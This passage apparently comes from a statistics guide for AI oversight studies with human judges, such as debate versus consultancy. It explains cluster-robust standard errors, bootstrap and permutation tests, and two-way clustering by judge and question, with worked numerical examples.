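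Even without bias, a variance estimated from twelve people is imprecise. If the true standard error were 2.5 points, the estimate would fall between about 1.5 and 3.5 in 95% of panels. Panels whose members happen to be alike produce short intervals, and those intervals miss the true value too often. The usual remedy is to replace the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For twelve judges the multiplier is 2.20, so the margin is 5.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 74.6% to 85.4%.

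If accuracies are roughly normal across judges, the basic robust formula with the multiplier of 1.96 cuts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test against a fixed benchmark from 56% to 8.7%. The factor of 12/11 lowers it to 7.6%, and using the t distribution brings it to 5%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from clustering rather than from the small-sample corrections. The basic formula would give a rate of 15% with five judges and about 6% with thirty.

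### A t-test on twelve numbers

The team would get the same interval, 74.6 to 85.4%, by running a one-sample t-test on the twelve judges' accuracies instead of analyzing the 3,000 individual judgments. The corrected cluster-robust method and the t-test are the same calculation when every judge contributes the same number of judgments.

The t-test can also compare two protocols. If all twelve judges work under both, the test uses each judge's difference between the protocols and has 11 degrees of freedom. If six judges work under each, it compares two groups of six judge averages and has 10 degrees of freedom. Suppose debate beats consultancy by 5 points, with the standard errors from the earlier comparison of designs (1.8 and 4.9 points). The interval is about 5 ± 4 points if every judge works under both protocols and 5 ± 11 if each works under only one.

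This test is easy to explain and hard to get wrong, so it's a good default for small panels. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes a version by Ibragimov and Müller (2010), who estimate the quantity of interest separately in each cluster and apply a t-test to the results. Their proof assumes that each cluster's estimate becomes normally distributed around the true value as the cluster grows, which can't happen when all the observations in a cluster share something, such as a judge's skill. With enough judgments, a judge's average settles at that judge's own accuracy, not the population's. The t-test on judges therefore relies on an older argument, which treats the twelve averages as independent draws from a roughly normal population.

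Collecting more judgments from each judge doesn't make accuracy normally distributed across judges. Suppose 95% of potential judges are right 85% of the time and the other 5% guess, with 50% accuracy, so the true average is 83.25%. More than half of all panels of twelve would include no guessers. The 95% interval from such a panel would typically be about 85% ± 1.4 percentage points, and would usually miss the true average. Over all panels, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 63% of the time.

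Gafarov and Ura (2026), in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, replace the usual multiplier with one that depends on the estimated skewness and kurtosis (how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the distribution is). In their simulations, this can noticeably improve control of false alarms with as few as 10 clusters. It wouldn't help if a panel of twelve happened to include no guessers, because their accuracies would show no sign of the skew in the pool they came from. Screening out applicants who guess helps more here because it makes the pool less skewed, as long as the team's claim is about people who would pass the screening.

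### What simulations show

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured false-alarm rates. They simulated datasets with a known effect of one variable on an outcome and 30 observations per cluster, then tested the true value at the 5% level with the multiplier of 1.96. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of clusters. The percentages below show how often the test rejected the true value.

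| Standard error | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 42.6 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 47.2 |
| Cluster-robust | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Jackknife | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

The jackknife is a variant of the robust standard error that recomputes the estimate leaving out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. With ten clusters, replacing the normal multiplier with one from the t distribution lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.9% to 8.2% for the usual robust standard error and from 9.0% to 5.4% for the jackknife. The false-alarm rate for the wild cluster bootstrap, a resampling method, stayed close to 5% throughout.

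The simulated data had a much higher correlation within clusters than the running example, which is one reason the naive test did so badly. The results for different cluster sizes apply better to that example. With ten clusters, increasing the size of each from 2 to 100 observations raised the naive false-alarm rate from 10.6% to 67.9%, while the robust rate fell slightly, from 13.7% to 11.5%. So having many judgments per judge doesn't make the robust method less trustworthy, but it also doesn't make up for having only ten judges.

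The same simulations cover both ways of assigning judges to protocols. When the variable of interest was constant within each of ten clusters, as when every judge sees only one protocol, the naive test gave false alarms 77.0% of the time, the usual robust test 18.3% and the jackknife 9.0%. When the variable changed independently across observations, as when a coin flip decides the protocol of each session, the usual robust test did worse than the naive one, with false alarms 10.3% of the time instead of 5.4%. But the simulated effect was the same in every cluster, and the naive test loses its advantage if debate helps some judges more than others.

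*Cluster-Robust Inference* rejects the rules of thumb that say 50 clusters are enough or, half jokingly, 42. In very favourable cases, the usual robust standard error with the t distribution is fairly reliable with 20 clusters, and in unfavourable ones it is unreliable with 200. The difference depends mostly on how unequal the clusters are. *Cluster-Robust Inference* advises particular caution with 12 or fewer clusters, even balanced ones, and with six or fewer on either side of a comparison. Both warnings apply to a study that assigns six of its twelve judges to each protocol.

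### When two judges supply most of the data

The factor of J/(J − 1) assumes that fitting the average shrinks every judge's residuals equally. In the concentrated version of the example, the two best judges give 1,000 judgments each, which pulls the pooled accuracy up to 86.6%. Their residuals add up to only 54 and 34 when measured from 86.6%, compared with 120 and 100 when measured from the judges' plain average of 80%.

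With the factor of 12/11, the robust standard error is 2.5 points, almost the same as for the balanced panel, while the model-based standard error from the design effect is 4.0 points. Part of the gap is systematic. If workloads are unrelated to skill, the basic formula's estimate averages only about 60% of the true variance under this division of work, compared with 92% when all judges contribute equally. The rest arises by chance, because the two busy judges are about equally accurate.

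This luck has a large effect on the robust standard error. If the judges at 82% and 80% had instead given 1,000 judgments each, it would have been 1.1 points. If the judges at 92% and 66% had done so, it would have been 6.4. The workloads and the model-based figure are the same in all these cases, so the robust standard error depends mostly on how similar the two busiest judges are.

Bell and McCaffrey (2002) developed corrections that treat each cluster according to its influence, which Pesaran and Xie and *Cluster-Robust Inference* both set out. Their bias-reduced estimator enlarges the residuals of influential clusters more. For a single accuracy, this means dividing each judge's squared sum by one minus that judge's share of the data. A judge with a third of the judgments gets an increase of 50%, and a judge with a thirtieth gets about 3%. The other estimator they proposed is the jackknife,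 which for a single accuracy is

variance = (J − 1)/J × Σ_j (accuracy without judge j − accuracy with everyone)²

It uses exactly the figures from leaving out one judge at a time.

| Standard error (points) | 250 judgments each | Two judges give 1,000, ten give 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Robust, basic formula | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Robust, with J/(J − 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias-reduced | 2.5 | 2.9 |
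| Jackknife | 2.5 | 3.3 |

All the repaired versions agree for the balanced panel. For the concentrated panel, the jackknife comes closest to the model-based figure. This fits *Cluster-Robust Inference*, which finds that tests based on the jackknife are usually the most reliable of the three, although they sometimes reject too rarely.

An accurate interval also requires the right multiplier for the standard error. Bell and McCaffrey estimate the degrees of freedom with the Satterthwaite approximation, which finds the t distribution that best matches how imprecise the variance estimate is. This gives 11 degrees of freedom when workloads are equal, as before, but only 3.4 for the concentrated panel, which also has twelve judges. The multiplier for that panel is then 3.0, and the interval around 86.6% is ± 8.6 points.

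That calculation assumes independent judgments, even though the method is meant for dependent ones. Imbens and Kolesár (2016) proposed a version that assumes equal correlation within each cluster. With a ρ of 0.042, it gives the concentrated panel only 1.5 degrees of freedom. The multiplier rises to about 6 and the margin to about 18 points, so the interval extends beyond 100%. That is useless for reporting, but it reflects how little can be learned from two people about the variation between judges. A t-test on the twelve judges' accuracies avoids the problem because no judge dominates it. It gives 80%, with an interval from 74.6% to 85.4%, and is suitable if the team wants to know the accuracy of a typical judge.

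Having many judges doesn't make the usual robust test reliable if one judge made a large share of the judgments. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cites simulations in which one cluster contained half of the sample. The test's false-alarm rate rose with the number of clusters and approached 50% when there were 201.

A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose one of 201 judges gives half of the judgments and differs from the population's average by a. The other 200 judges' deviations largely cancel, so the pooled accuracy is wrong by about a/2. That judge's residuals are also about a/2 each, and because they make up half of the data, the standard error is about a/4. The error is therefore about twice the standard error whatever a is, which is so close to the significance threshold of 1.97 standard errors that the test rejects the true value nearly half of the time.

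Comparisons can fail in the same way when too few judges work under one of the protocols. If eleven judges see only debates and one sees only consultancies, the estimated consultancy accuracy is that one judge's accuracy, so that judge's residuals sum to zero and contribute nothing to the estimated variance. For judges who vary as much as those in the running example, the true standard error of the difference would be about 9.0 points, but the robust formula would typically give about 2.6. Adding more debate judges wouldn't help. Pesaran and Xie prove that the relative bias in such comparisons depends on the size of the smaller group, not on the total number of clusters. Their correction removes most of the bias when both groups are reasonably large, but it can produce a negative variance estimate when one group has only two clusters.

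### Choosing the cluster

The formula can be computed for any grouping of the judgments, including groupings that miss the dependence between them. An analyst could group the judgments by session, question, judge or recruitment platform, and the resulting standard errors can differ greatly.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* demonstrates this with 1.5 million American records, which it uses to estimate whether minimum wages affect teenagers' employment. The analyses differ only in how they group the records, and all give the same negative estimate.

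| Clusters | Number | Estimate divided by its standard error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −5.3 | below 0.000001 |
| State in one year | 765 | −2.6 | 0.008 |
| State | 51 | −1.4 | 0.18 |
| Region | 9 | −1.0 | 0.34 |

The paper favours clustering by state rather than by state and year. Clustering by state and year accounts for everyone in a state having the same minimum wage that year, but the 15 clusters from one state aren't independent. A state that raises its minimum wage usually keeps it there, and its labour market this year resembles last year's. Clustering by session would be a similar mistake in a debate study where judges report a probability after every round. It would allow for the dependence between rounds of one debate but ignore the dependence between debates with the same judge.

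Grouping too coarsely can also make confidence intervals very wide. If the judges come from two online platforms, clustering by platform leaves one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7 on the standard error. A common rule, which *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes as the more conservative one, is to choose the level that gives the largest standard error. Analysts should also never cluster more finely than the level at which they assigned the treatment, which is the judge if each judge has only one protocol.

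Using a significance test to decide whether to cluster by judge is riskier. The test will sometimes miss real dependence, especially in a small panel, and the analyst will then use an unclustered standard error that is too small.

AI researchers first used this method to cluster questions rather than judges. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that papers seldom reported any measure of uncertainty with language models' benchmark scores, and proposed adding standard errors. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, so Miller recommended clustering by group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages, it was 1.88 times the naive one. Miller also suggested reporting the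 number of clusters next to the number of questions.

Miller's formula is the basic one, with no correction for small numbers of clusters and a multiplier of 1.96. That hardly matters with 250 problems or the 588 passages in DROP. But a study with twelve judges that uses the formula will have the false-alarm rate of 8.7% calculated above, or a much higher one if a few judges make a large share of the judgments.

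The choice of cluster matters more than the missing repair. Miller's clusters suit a claim about how a model would do on other questions, and a benchmark with an answer key has no judges to vary. In an oversight study, clustering by question puts different judges' verdicts on the same question together and treats one judge's verdicts on different questions as independent. If each of the 3,000 debates in the running example were about a different question, every cluster would contain one judgment, and the clustered standard error would be the naive 0.73. (An analyst can also cluster by judge and question at once, with a different formula.)

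This happened with real data in January 2026. Lee, who cites Miller, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers to the same prompt. Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones clustered by prompt to check whether dependence between votes explained why small differences between models were hard to detect. The median ratio of the variances was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Lee concluded that the differences were hard to detect because they were small, not because the votes were dependent.

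Clustering by prompt could hardly have changed the result. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found that more than 99.9% of the prompt clusters contained a single vote, and the largest contained two. The check does rule out inflation from reused prompts, which was a reasonable concern. It doesn't measure the effect of repeat votes by the same person, because it treats votes on different prompts as independent even if one visitor cast all of them. Repeat voters may be rare within any one pair of models, in which case clustering by voter would also change little, but checking that requires knowing who cast each vote.

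Even a very small correlation between votes in the same cluster would matter if repeat voting were common. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% preference for one model with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. If all the votes belonged to one cluster, a correlation of 0.0001 would raise that to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes from that cluster would be enough.

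## Resampling judges instead of judgments

Cluster-robust standard errors use a formula to estimate how much an accuracy would change if the team repeated its study with other judges. The bootstrap, which Brad Efron invented, estimates the same thing by simulation. It treats the data as a stand-in for the population, draws many artificial samples from them and measures how much the result varies. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the analyst should normally draw these samples the way the original data were drawn. An oversight team recruits judges and collects many verdicts from each, so the analyst should resample judges.

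### The judge-level bootstrap

For a study with J judges, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw J judges at random from the J in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgments of every judge drawn. A judge drawn twice contributes all of them twice.
3. Recompute the accuracy, or the difference between two protocols, from this artificial dataset.
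4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error, and the range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the same procedure for diagnostic tests on pigs, resampling by animal. Economists call this procedure the pairs cluster bootstrap.

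In the running example, one draw might include the judges with accuracies of 92, 86 and 78% twice each and leave out those with 90, 84 and 66%. The other six judges appear once each, and the accuracy for that draw is 81.3%. Over many draws, the standard error is about 2.4 points and the percentile interval runs from about 75.4 to 84.6%.

If the analyst instead draws 3,000 single judgments, every artificial dataset contains close to 250 judgments from each judge. The mix of strong and weak judges hardly changes, so the standard error is 0.73 points and the interval is 78.6 to 81.4%, the same as the naive result. A paper that reports "bootstrapped confidence intervals" may therefore have the same flaw as one that uses the naive formula, and readers need to know whether the researchers resampled judges or judgments.

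When a study compares debate with consultancy and all twelve judges worked under both protocols, each draw should include a judge's debates and consultancies together, so that the judge's skill still cancels out. Drawing debate judges and consultancy judges separately would roughly double the standard error when the effect of the protocol varies between judges by 4 points. If six judges worked under debate and the other six under consultancy, the analyst should draw six from each group.

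### Why the percentile interval is too short

The t-test on the twelve judges' accuracies gave an interval of 74.6 to 85.4%, which is wider than the percentile interval for two reasons.

The first is the downward bias that the basic cluster-robust formula also has. The bootstrap variance is (J − 1)/J of its proper size, so the standard error is 2.37 points instead of 2.47.

When separate groups are compared, the shortfall depends on each group's size. With six judges per protocol, the bootstrap standard error of the difference is about 9% too small. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes an extreme case, a British government survey of welfare cheating that had only two people in each stratum. The bootstrap standard error there would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2), or 29%.

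The percentile interval also does not account for the error in estimating the variance from twelve people. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, while the t interval extends 2.20. Together, the two shortfalls make the percentile interval 15% shorter than the t interval. If accuracies are roughly normal across judges, the percentile interval misses the true value 8.7% of the time, as often as the basic robust formula does. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives miss rates of about 15% with five observations, 10% with ten, 7% with twenty and just under 6% with eighty.

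Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the endpoints more stable, so two analysts with the same data get nearly the same interval, but the interval still depends on the same twelve people. According to the same paper, the belief that the bootstrap suits small samples and classical formulas suit large ones is backward.

A simple fix is to use more extreme percentiles. For twelve judges, the paper's formula for this "expanded" interval gives roughly the 1.1th and 98.9th percentiles, which widens the interval back to about 74.6 to 85.4%.

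### Studentised intervals

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, also allows for the uncertainty in the standard error. In each resample, the analyst subtracts the original accuracy from the new one and divides by a standard error computed from that resample. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting 10,000 t-values replace the −2.20 and 2.20 from the t distribution. The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval, and vice versa.

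This helps when accuracies are skewed. Suppose a few judges in a pool are very weak. A panel that happens to include too few of them will have too high an average and too small a standard error, so the interval should extend further below the average than above it. The running example is only slightly skewed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives a formula that closely matched the studentised interval in the paper's own example. For the twelve judges, this formula gives 74.3 to 85.2%, almost the same as the t interval.

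For a strongly skewed population, the paper calculates how many observations each method needs before its miss rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The studentised interval needs about 100, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800. No oversight study has 2,400 human judges who each give many verdicts, so an analyst who suspects strong skew has good reason to prefer the studentised interval.

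Like the correction by Gafarov and Ura, resampling judges can't help when a panel happens to include none of the weak judges from the pool it was drawn from. The method also becomes erratic with tiny panels, because some resamples consist mostly of one judge and have a standard error near zero. With five judges, one resample in 625 is the same judge drawn five times, and its t-value is undefined.

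### Whether to resample judgments within judges

Judges' observed accuracies vary because of both skill and luck, so drawing whole judges captures both. Then redrawing each judge's verdicts would count the luck twice.

With 250 judgments per judge, chance adds little variation to each judge's results, so redrawing verdicts as well as judges raises the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.5 points. This increase cancels the shortfall from dividing by 12, but only by coincidence. With ten judgments per judge, the true standard error would be about 4.3 points, and redrawing both would typically give about 5.3.

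Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, tested a two-level bootstrap that avoids the double counting by first shrinking the cluster averages towards the overall average. They compared it with resampling whole clusters and with the cluster-robust standard error, using simulated trials with 6, 12 or 24 clusters per treatment group and skewed patient-level costs. They generated 20,000 datasets for each combination of settings. For both bootstraps they used bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) intervals, which adjust the percentiles for bias and skewness but correct neither of the plain percentile interval's two shortfalls.

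Averaged over groups of settings, the 95% intervals from the robust standard error contained the true difference 93.5 to 94.8% of the time, compared with 86.4 to 93.8% for the two bootstraps. The two-level bootstrap always did better than drawing whole clusters but never as well as the robust method. This is somewhat surprising, because researchers often use the bootstrap for skewed data. Flynn and Peters conclude that the bootstrap is probably worth considering only with at least 24 clusters per group and extremely skewed data.

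Their clusters were all the same size, but when workloads differ, the resamples differ in size too. In the concentrated version of the running example, where two judges give 1,000 judgments each and ten give 100, about 11% of resamples contain neither of the busy judges. Those resamples have only 1,200 judgments and an accuracy near 78%, while most of the others have an accuracy between 83 and 90%. The bootstrap standard error is about 3.4 points, close to the jackknife's 3.3, but the resampled accuracies form two separate humps, and the percentile interval of roughly 76 to 90% depends mainly on how often the busy judges are absent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* treats multiple peaks as a sign that the bootstrap is probably unreliable, so an analyst should plot the results before using them. Resampling the judge-averaged accuracy avoids the problem because every judge then counts equally.

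### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all the judges and their workloads in every artificial dataset and randomises the signs of their residuals. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed it, and in their simulations its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

Suppose the team wants to know whether its 80% is better than the 75% that judges achieved under an older protocol.

1. Compute the usual t-value. The difference is 5 points and the cluster-robust standard error is 2.47, so t is 2.02.
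2. Impose the null hypothesis that the true accuracy is 75%, by measuring residuals from 75% instead of 80%. A correct judgment then has a residual of 0.25 and a wrong one −0.75.
3. Flip a coin for each judge. On heads, keep the judge's residuals as they are, and on tails, reverse the signs of all of them.
4. Add the new residuals to 75% to get artificial scores, and recompute the average, its cluster-robust standard error and the t-value for the hypothesis of 75%.
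5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The p-value is the share of artificial t-values that are at least 2.02 in either direction.

Some of the artificial scores, such as 0.5 and 1.5, are not realistic verdicts, but only each judge's total matters. Flipping all of a judge's residuals together preserves the correlation between them.

With twelve judges there are only 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns of flips, so the analyst can check every one instead of sampling them at random. In this example, 312 patterns give a t-value of at least 2.02 in absolute value, for a p-value of 0.076. The t-test on the judges' accuracies gives 0.068. With the naive standard error, the same 5-point gap from the benchmark would be almost seven standard errors.

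Repeating the test for other benchmarks produces a confidence interval of all the accuracies that the test does not reject. Its lower end here is between 74.0 and 74.5%, slightly below the t interval's. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends almost always using some version of this bootstrap for regressions with clustered data, and generally prefers it to drawing whole clusters. Drawing whole clusters, however, works with any model, including the logistic regressions that analysts often use for right-or-wrong verdicts.

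The theory for small panels is less reassuring than the simulations. Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, prove that a version that doesn't divide by a standard error is valid with few clusters if the explanatory variables have similar distributions in each cluster. Under the same condition, the usual version may reject slightly too often, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as clusters are added. *Randomization Inference* (2024) calls these conditions rather restrictive. A study meets the requirement of similar distributions if every judge sees 125 debates and 125 consultancies, but not if each judge sees only one protocol.

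### When one or two judges dominate

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the real workloads, so it works better than drawing whole judges when workloads are moderately unequal. But it yields little information when two people dominate the panel. Suppose the team compares the 86.6% in the concentrated example with a benchmark of 80%. The usual robust test, with the small-sample correction and the t distribution, gives a p-value of about 0.025, while the wild cluster bootstrap gives 0.42.

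The two busy judges are both well above 80%, and their residuals outweigh everybody else's. The coin flips give both of them the same sign in half of the patterns, and most of those patterns produce a t-value at least as extreme as the real one. The high p-value fairly reflects how little two people can tell us. However, the test has very little power, so it would probably miss a real improvement.

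Adding more judges with small workloads doesn't necessarily solve this. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) shows that a closely related test becomes valid as the number of clusters grows, even if the clusters differ, as long as Σn_j²/(Σn_j)² approaches zero. That quantity is one divided by the effective number of judges, so the effective number has to keep growing. It can't exceed 4 while one person supplies half of the data. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the wild cluster bootstrap can fail even with an unlimited number of clusters if the cluster totals are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. Accuracy can't vary that much, but workloads on an open platform might come close.

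The wild cluster bootstrap fails in a different way when very few judges work under one of the protocols. If eleven judges see only debates and one sees only consultancies, the usual robust test finds false differences far too often, while the bootstrap almost never finds a difference, even when one exists. *Cluster-Robust Inference* explains that the artificial t-values spread out as the real one grows, so even a large difference doesn't stand out from them. A researcher could easily misread the high p-value as evidence that the protocols are equally good.

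### Flipping the signs of judges' differences

When every judge works under both protocols, the simplest resampling test uses only one number per judge. Suppose each of the twelve judges sees 125 debates and 125 consultancies, and they get the following numbers of additional verdicts right under debate:

17, 15, 13, 11, 10, 9, 6, 5, 2, −1, −4, −8

The twelve judges' differences average 6.25 out of 125, or 5 percentage points. If the protocol made no difference, a judge who got 17 more right under debate could just as easily have got 17 more right under consultancy. The analyst therefore tries all 4,096 combinations of plus and minus signs on the differences and counts those whose average is at least 5 points from zero. There are 94, so the p-value is 0.023. A t-test on the same differences gives 0.018.

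The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative for each judge. Random assignment can guarantee this. If the team randomly chose which half of each judge's sessions would be debates, and the protocol affected no verdict, then swapping the labels "debate" and "consultancy" would give an equally likely dataset.

A weaker null hypothesis, that debate makes no difference on average, does not imply symmetry. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 1 point for nine in ten people and lowers it by 9 points for the rest, so the average effect is zero. A panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including only people whom debate helps. With enough judgments to measure each difference precisely, all twelve differences would then be positive, and the test would wrongly show a highly significant benefit, as would the t-test.

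The sign-flip test doesn't require judges to be as similar as the wild cluster bootstrap does. *Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021) points out that neither a sign-flip test on estimates from each cluster nor the t-test of Ibragimov and Müller imposes the bootstrap's similarity conditions. One judge's difference can be much noisier than another's without invalidating the sign-flip test, as long as each difference is symmetrically distributed.

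The number of judges also limits how small the p-value can be. Reversing every sign gives an average of the same size as the real one, so at least two sign patterns are always as extreme as the data. With twelve judges, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. With five, it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level, however much debate helps the five judges. With six, the minimum is 0.031, but the result is significant only if all six differences have the same sign.

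The wild cluster bootstrap runs into the same limit with small panels. A common remedy is to multiply each judge's residuals by one of six numbers instead of by 1 or −1. With five judges, this gives 7,776 possible patterns instead of 32, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that it sometimes works much better with very few clusters. But five judges are still a small sample, and symmetry does not make the added patterns equally likely.

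### Permuting judges between protocols

If each judge worked under only one protocol, the analyst has no within-judge differences to flip, but can reassign the judges to protocols in every possible way and recompute the gap each time. Twelve judges can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or 0.002. In the comparison of designs, with the panel's accuracies held fixed, roughly three in ten splits produced a gap of at least 5 points, so a 5-point gap between two such groups would have a p-value of about 0.3.

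With three judges per protocol, there are only 20 ways to split the judges, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four per protocol, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 0.029. With eleven judges on debate and one on consultancy, there are 12 ways, and the minimum is 1/12, or 0.083.

Permutation tests can also give different answers from t-tests in larger samples when the groups are very unequal in size and the data are skewed. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes a dispute over whether the American phone company Verizon repaired its competitors' lines more slowly than its own. For 1,664 repairs to Verizon's own lines and 23 to competitors' lines, a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0045 and a permutation test gave 0.0171. The regulator's threshold was 0.01, so the difference was significant under the t-test but not under the permutation test.

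A permutation test is exact if the team assigned the judges at random and the null hypothesis is that the protocol affects nobody. It is not guaranteed to be exact if the judges chose their own protocol, or if the stronger applicants went to one protocol. In randomised experiments, the test can be a useful check on published results. *Cluster-Robust Inference* cites a 2019 study by Young that applied such tests to 53 published experiments and found that many results reported as significant no longer were. This was especially common where a few clusters or observations had a large influence.

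### How many judges each method needs

The following table gives rough minimums, which rise with skew and unequal workloads. The BCa figure comes from Flynn and Peters, and the studentised-interval figures are based on *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The minimums for the last three methods follow from counting the possible patterns. For the plain percentile interval, the miss rates given earlier are a better guide.

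| Method | Rough minimum number of judges | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge-level bootstrap, BCa interval | 24 per protocol | Similar workloads |
| Judge-level bootstrap, studentised interval | About 10, or 100 if accuracies are strongly skewed | Similar workloads |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 6, with a second method as a check up to 12 | Similar mix of protocols for each judge |
| Sign-flip test | 6 | Symmetric differences under the null hypothesis |
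| Permutation test | 4 per protocol | Random assignment of judges |

The advice to check the wild cluster bootstrap against a second method is based on the warning about small panels in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. A sign-flip test can reach significance with six judges, but with so few it will often miss a real effect.

A team with twelve judges and equal workloads gains little by bootstrapping a plain accuracy, because the t-test is simpler and its interval is more accurate than the bootstrap's percentile interval. The judge-level bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple standard error, such as the ratio of the error rates under two protocols. It is a poor choice for the median judge's accuracy, because in a small panel the median depends on the gaps between the two or three judges in the middle.

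## Judges and questions as two sources of variation

Resampling whole judges also captures the variation from the choice of questions, as long as every debate is about a different question, because each judge then brings a separate set of questions into the resample. But many studies give the same questions to several judges, and a quotation that misleads one judge will often mislead others. Judgments on the same question are then correlated, just as judgments by the same judge are. Each judge answers many questions and each question goes to many judges, so neither grouping fits inside the other.

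### Judge, question and residual

Suppose 20 judges all answer the same 50 questions, and 80% of their 1,000 judgments are correct. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, models data like these as an overall average plus a term for the row (here the judge), a term for the column (the question) and a residual. The residual is whatever is peculiar to one judge's attempt at one question, including chance. The variance of a single judgment then has three parts:

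p(1 − p) = σ_J² + σ_Q² + σ_E²

Here σ_J² is the variance in accuracy between judges (σ_b² in the earlier formulas), σ_Q² is the variance in accuracy between questions, and σ_E² is the residual variance. If J judges all answer Q questions, the variance of the overall accuracy is

σ_J²/J + σ_Q²/Q + σ_E²/(JQ)

Adding questions doesn't shrink the first term, nor does adding judges shrink the second. Either term can dominate with 20 judges and 50 questions. In the table below, only the spread in question difficulty changes. The judges differ as much as in the running example, with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

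| | Questions differ by 5 points (SD) | Questions differ by 20 points (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance from judges | 63% | 27% |
| Share from questions | 9% | 64% |
| Share from the residual | 28% | 9% |
| Standard error (points) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| With 40 judges instead of 20 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| With 100 questions instead of 50 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The judge and question parts are equal when the standard deviation between questions is about 13 points. A team that doesn't know whether its questions vary by more or less than that can't tell whether to recruit more judges or write more questions. The naive standard error is 1.3 points in both columns.

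### What extra ratings per question buy

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, asked how to divide a budget between items and ratings per item. They fitted a simulator to seven datasets, most of them human ratings of offensive or abusive text. They used it to generate ratings from people, an ideal AI model and a slightly degraded one, to find out how much data it takes to tell the two models apart. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough to distinguish them.

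Whether it was better to add items or ratings per item depended on the metric. Mean absolute error is the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and people's mean rating. With 1,000 items, reaching significance with this metric took at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, Homan and colleagues often got better results with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings of each. In one simulation based on toxicity ratings, 20 items with 100 ratings each were enough. A metric that counts only the items on which one model comes closer to people's average generally improved more with extra items.

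These results don't apply directly to debate studies. In the simulations, people's average rating is the standard of truth, so noise in that average hides small differences between models. A debate study usually has an answer key, so it doesn't need many verdicts on a question to establish the right answer.

The simulations also treat ratings of different items as independent, which Homan and colleagues say is valid if, for example, each person rates at most one item. Under this assumption, extra ratings reduce the variance within items but not between them. In a study with few judges, extra ratings from new judges reduce both the judge and residual parts of the variance, while extra ratings from the existing judges reduce only the residual part, which is often the smallest.

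The twelve judges in the running example could each get their own 250 questions or all share the same 250. If questions differ by 20 points, the standard error is 2.5 points with separate questions and 2.7 with shared ones. Sharing questions helps measure agreement between judges, but the same 3,000 judgments then provide slightly less information about accuracy.

### Clustering both ways at once

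When all judges answer the same questions, clustering only by judge misses the variation that comes from the questions. A hard question lowers every judge's score, so it creates no differences between judges, which are what the formula measures. With the more varied questions, clustering by judge gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the correct figure is 3.5.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extend the cluster-robust formula to groupings that cross. The analyst computes three variances and combines them:

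variance = (clustered by judge) + (clustered by question) − (clustered by judge and question together)

The first variance adds up the products of residuals from every pair of judgments that share a judge, and the second does the same for pairs that share a question. Both include each judgment paired with itself, so subtracting the third variance removes the double count. If each judge answers each question once, every cluster in the third variance contains a single judgment, so the third variance equals the naive variance. For the varied questions, the combined variance is 4.5 + 9.1 − 1.6 = 12.0 squared percentage points, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

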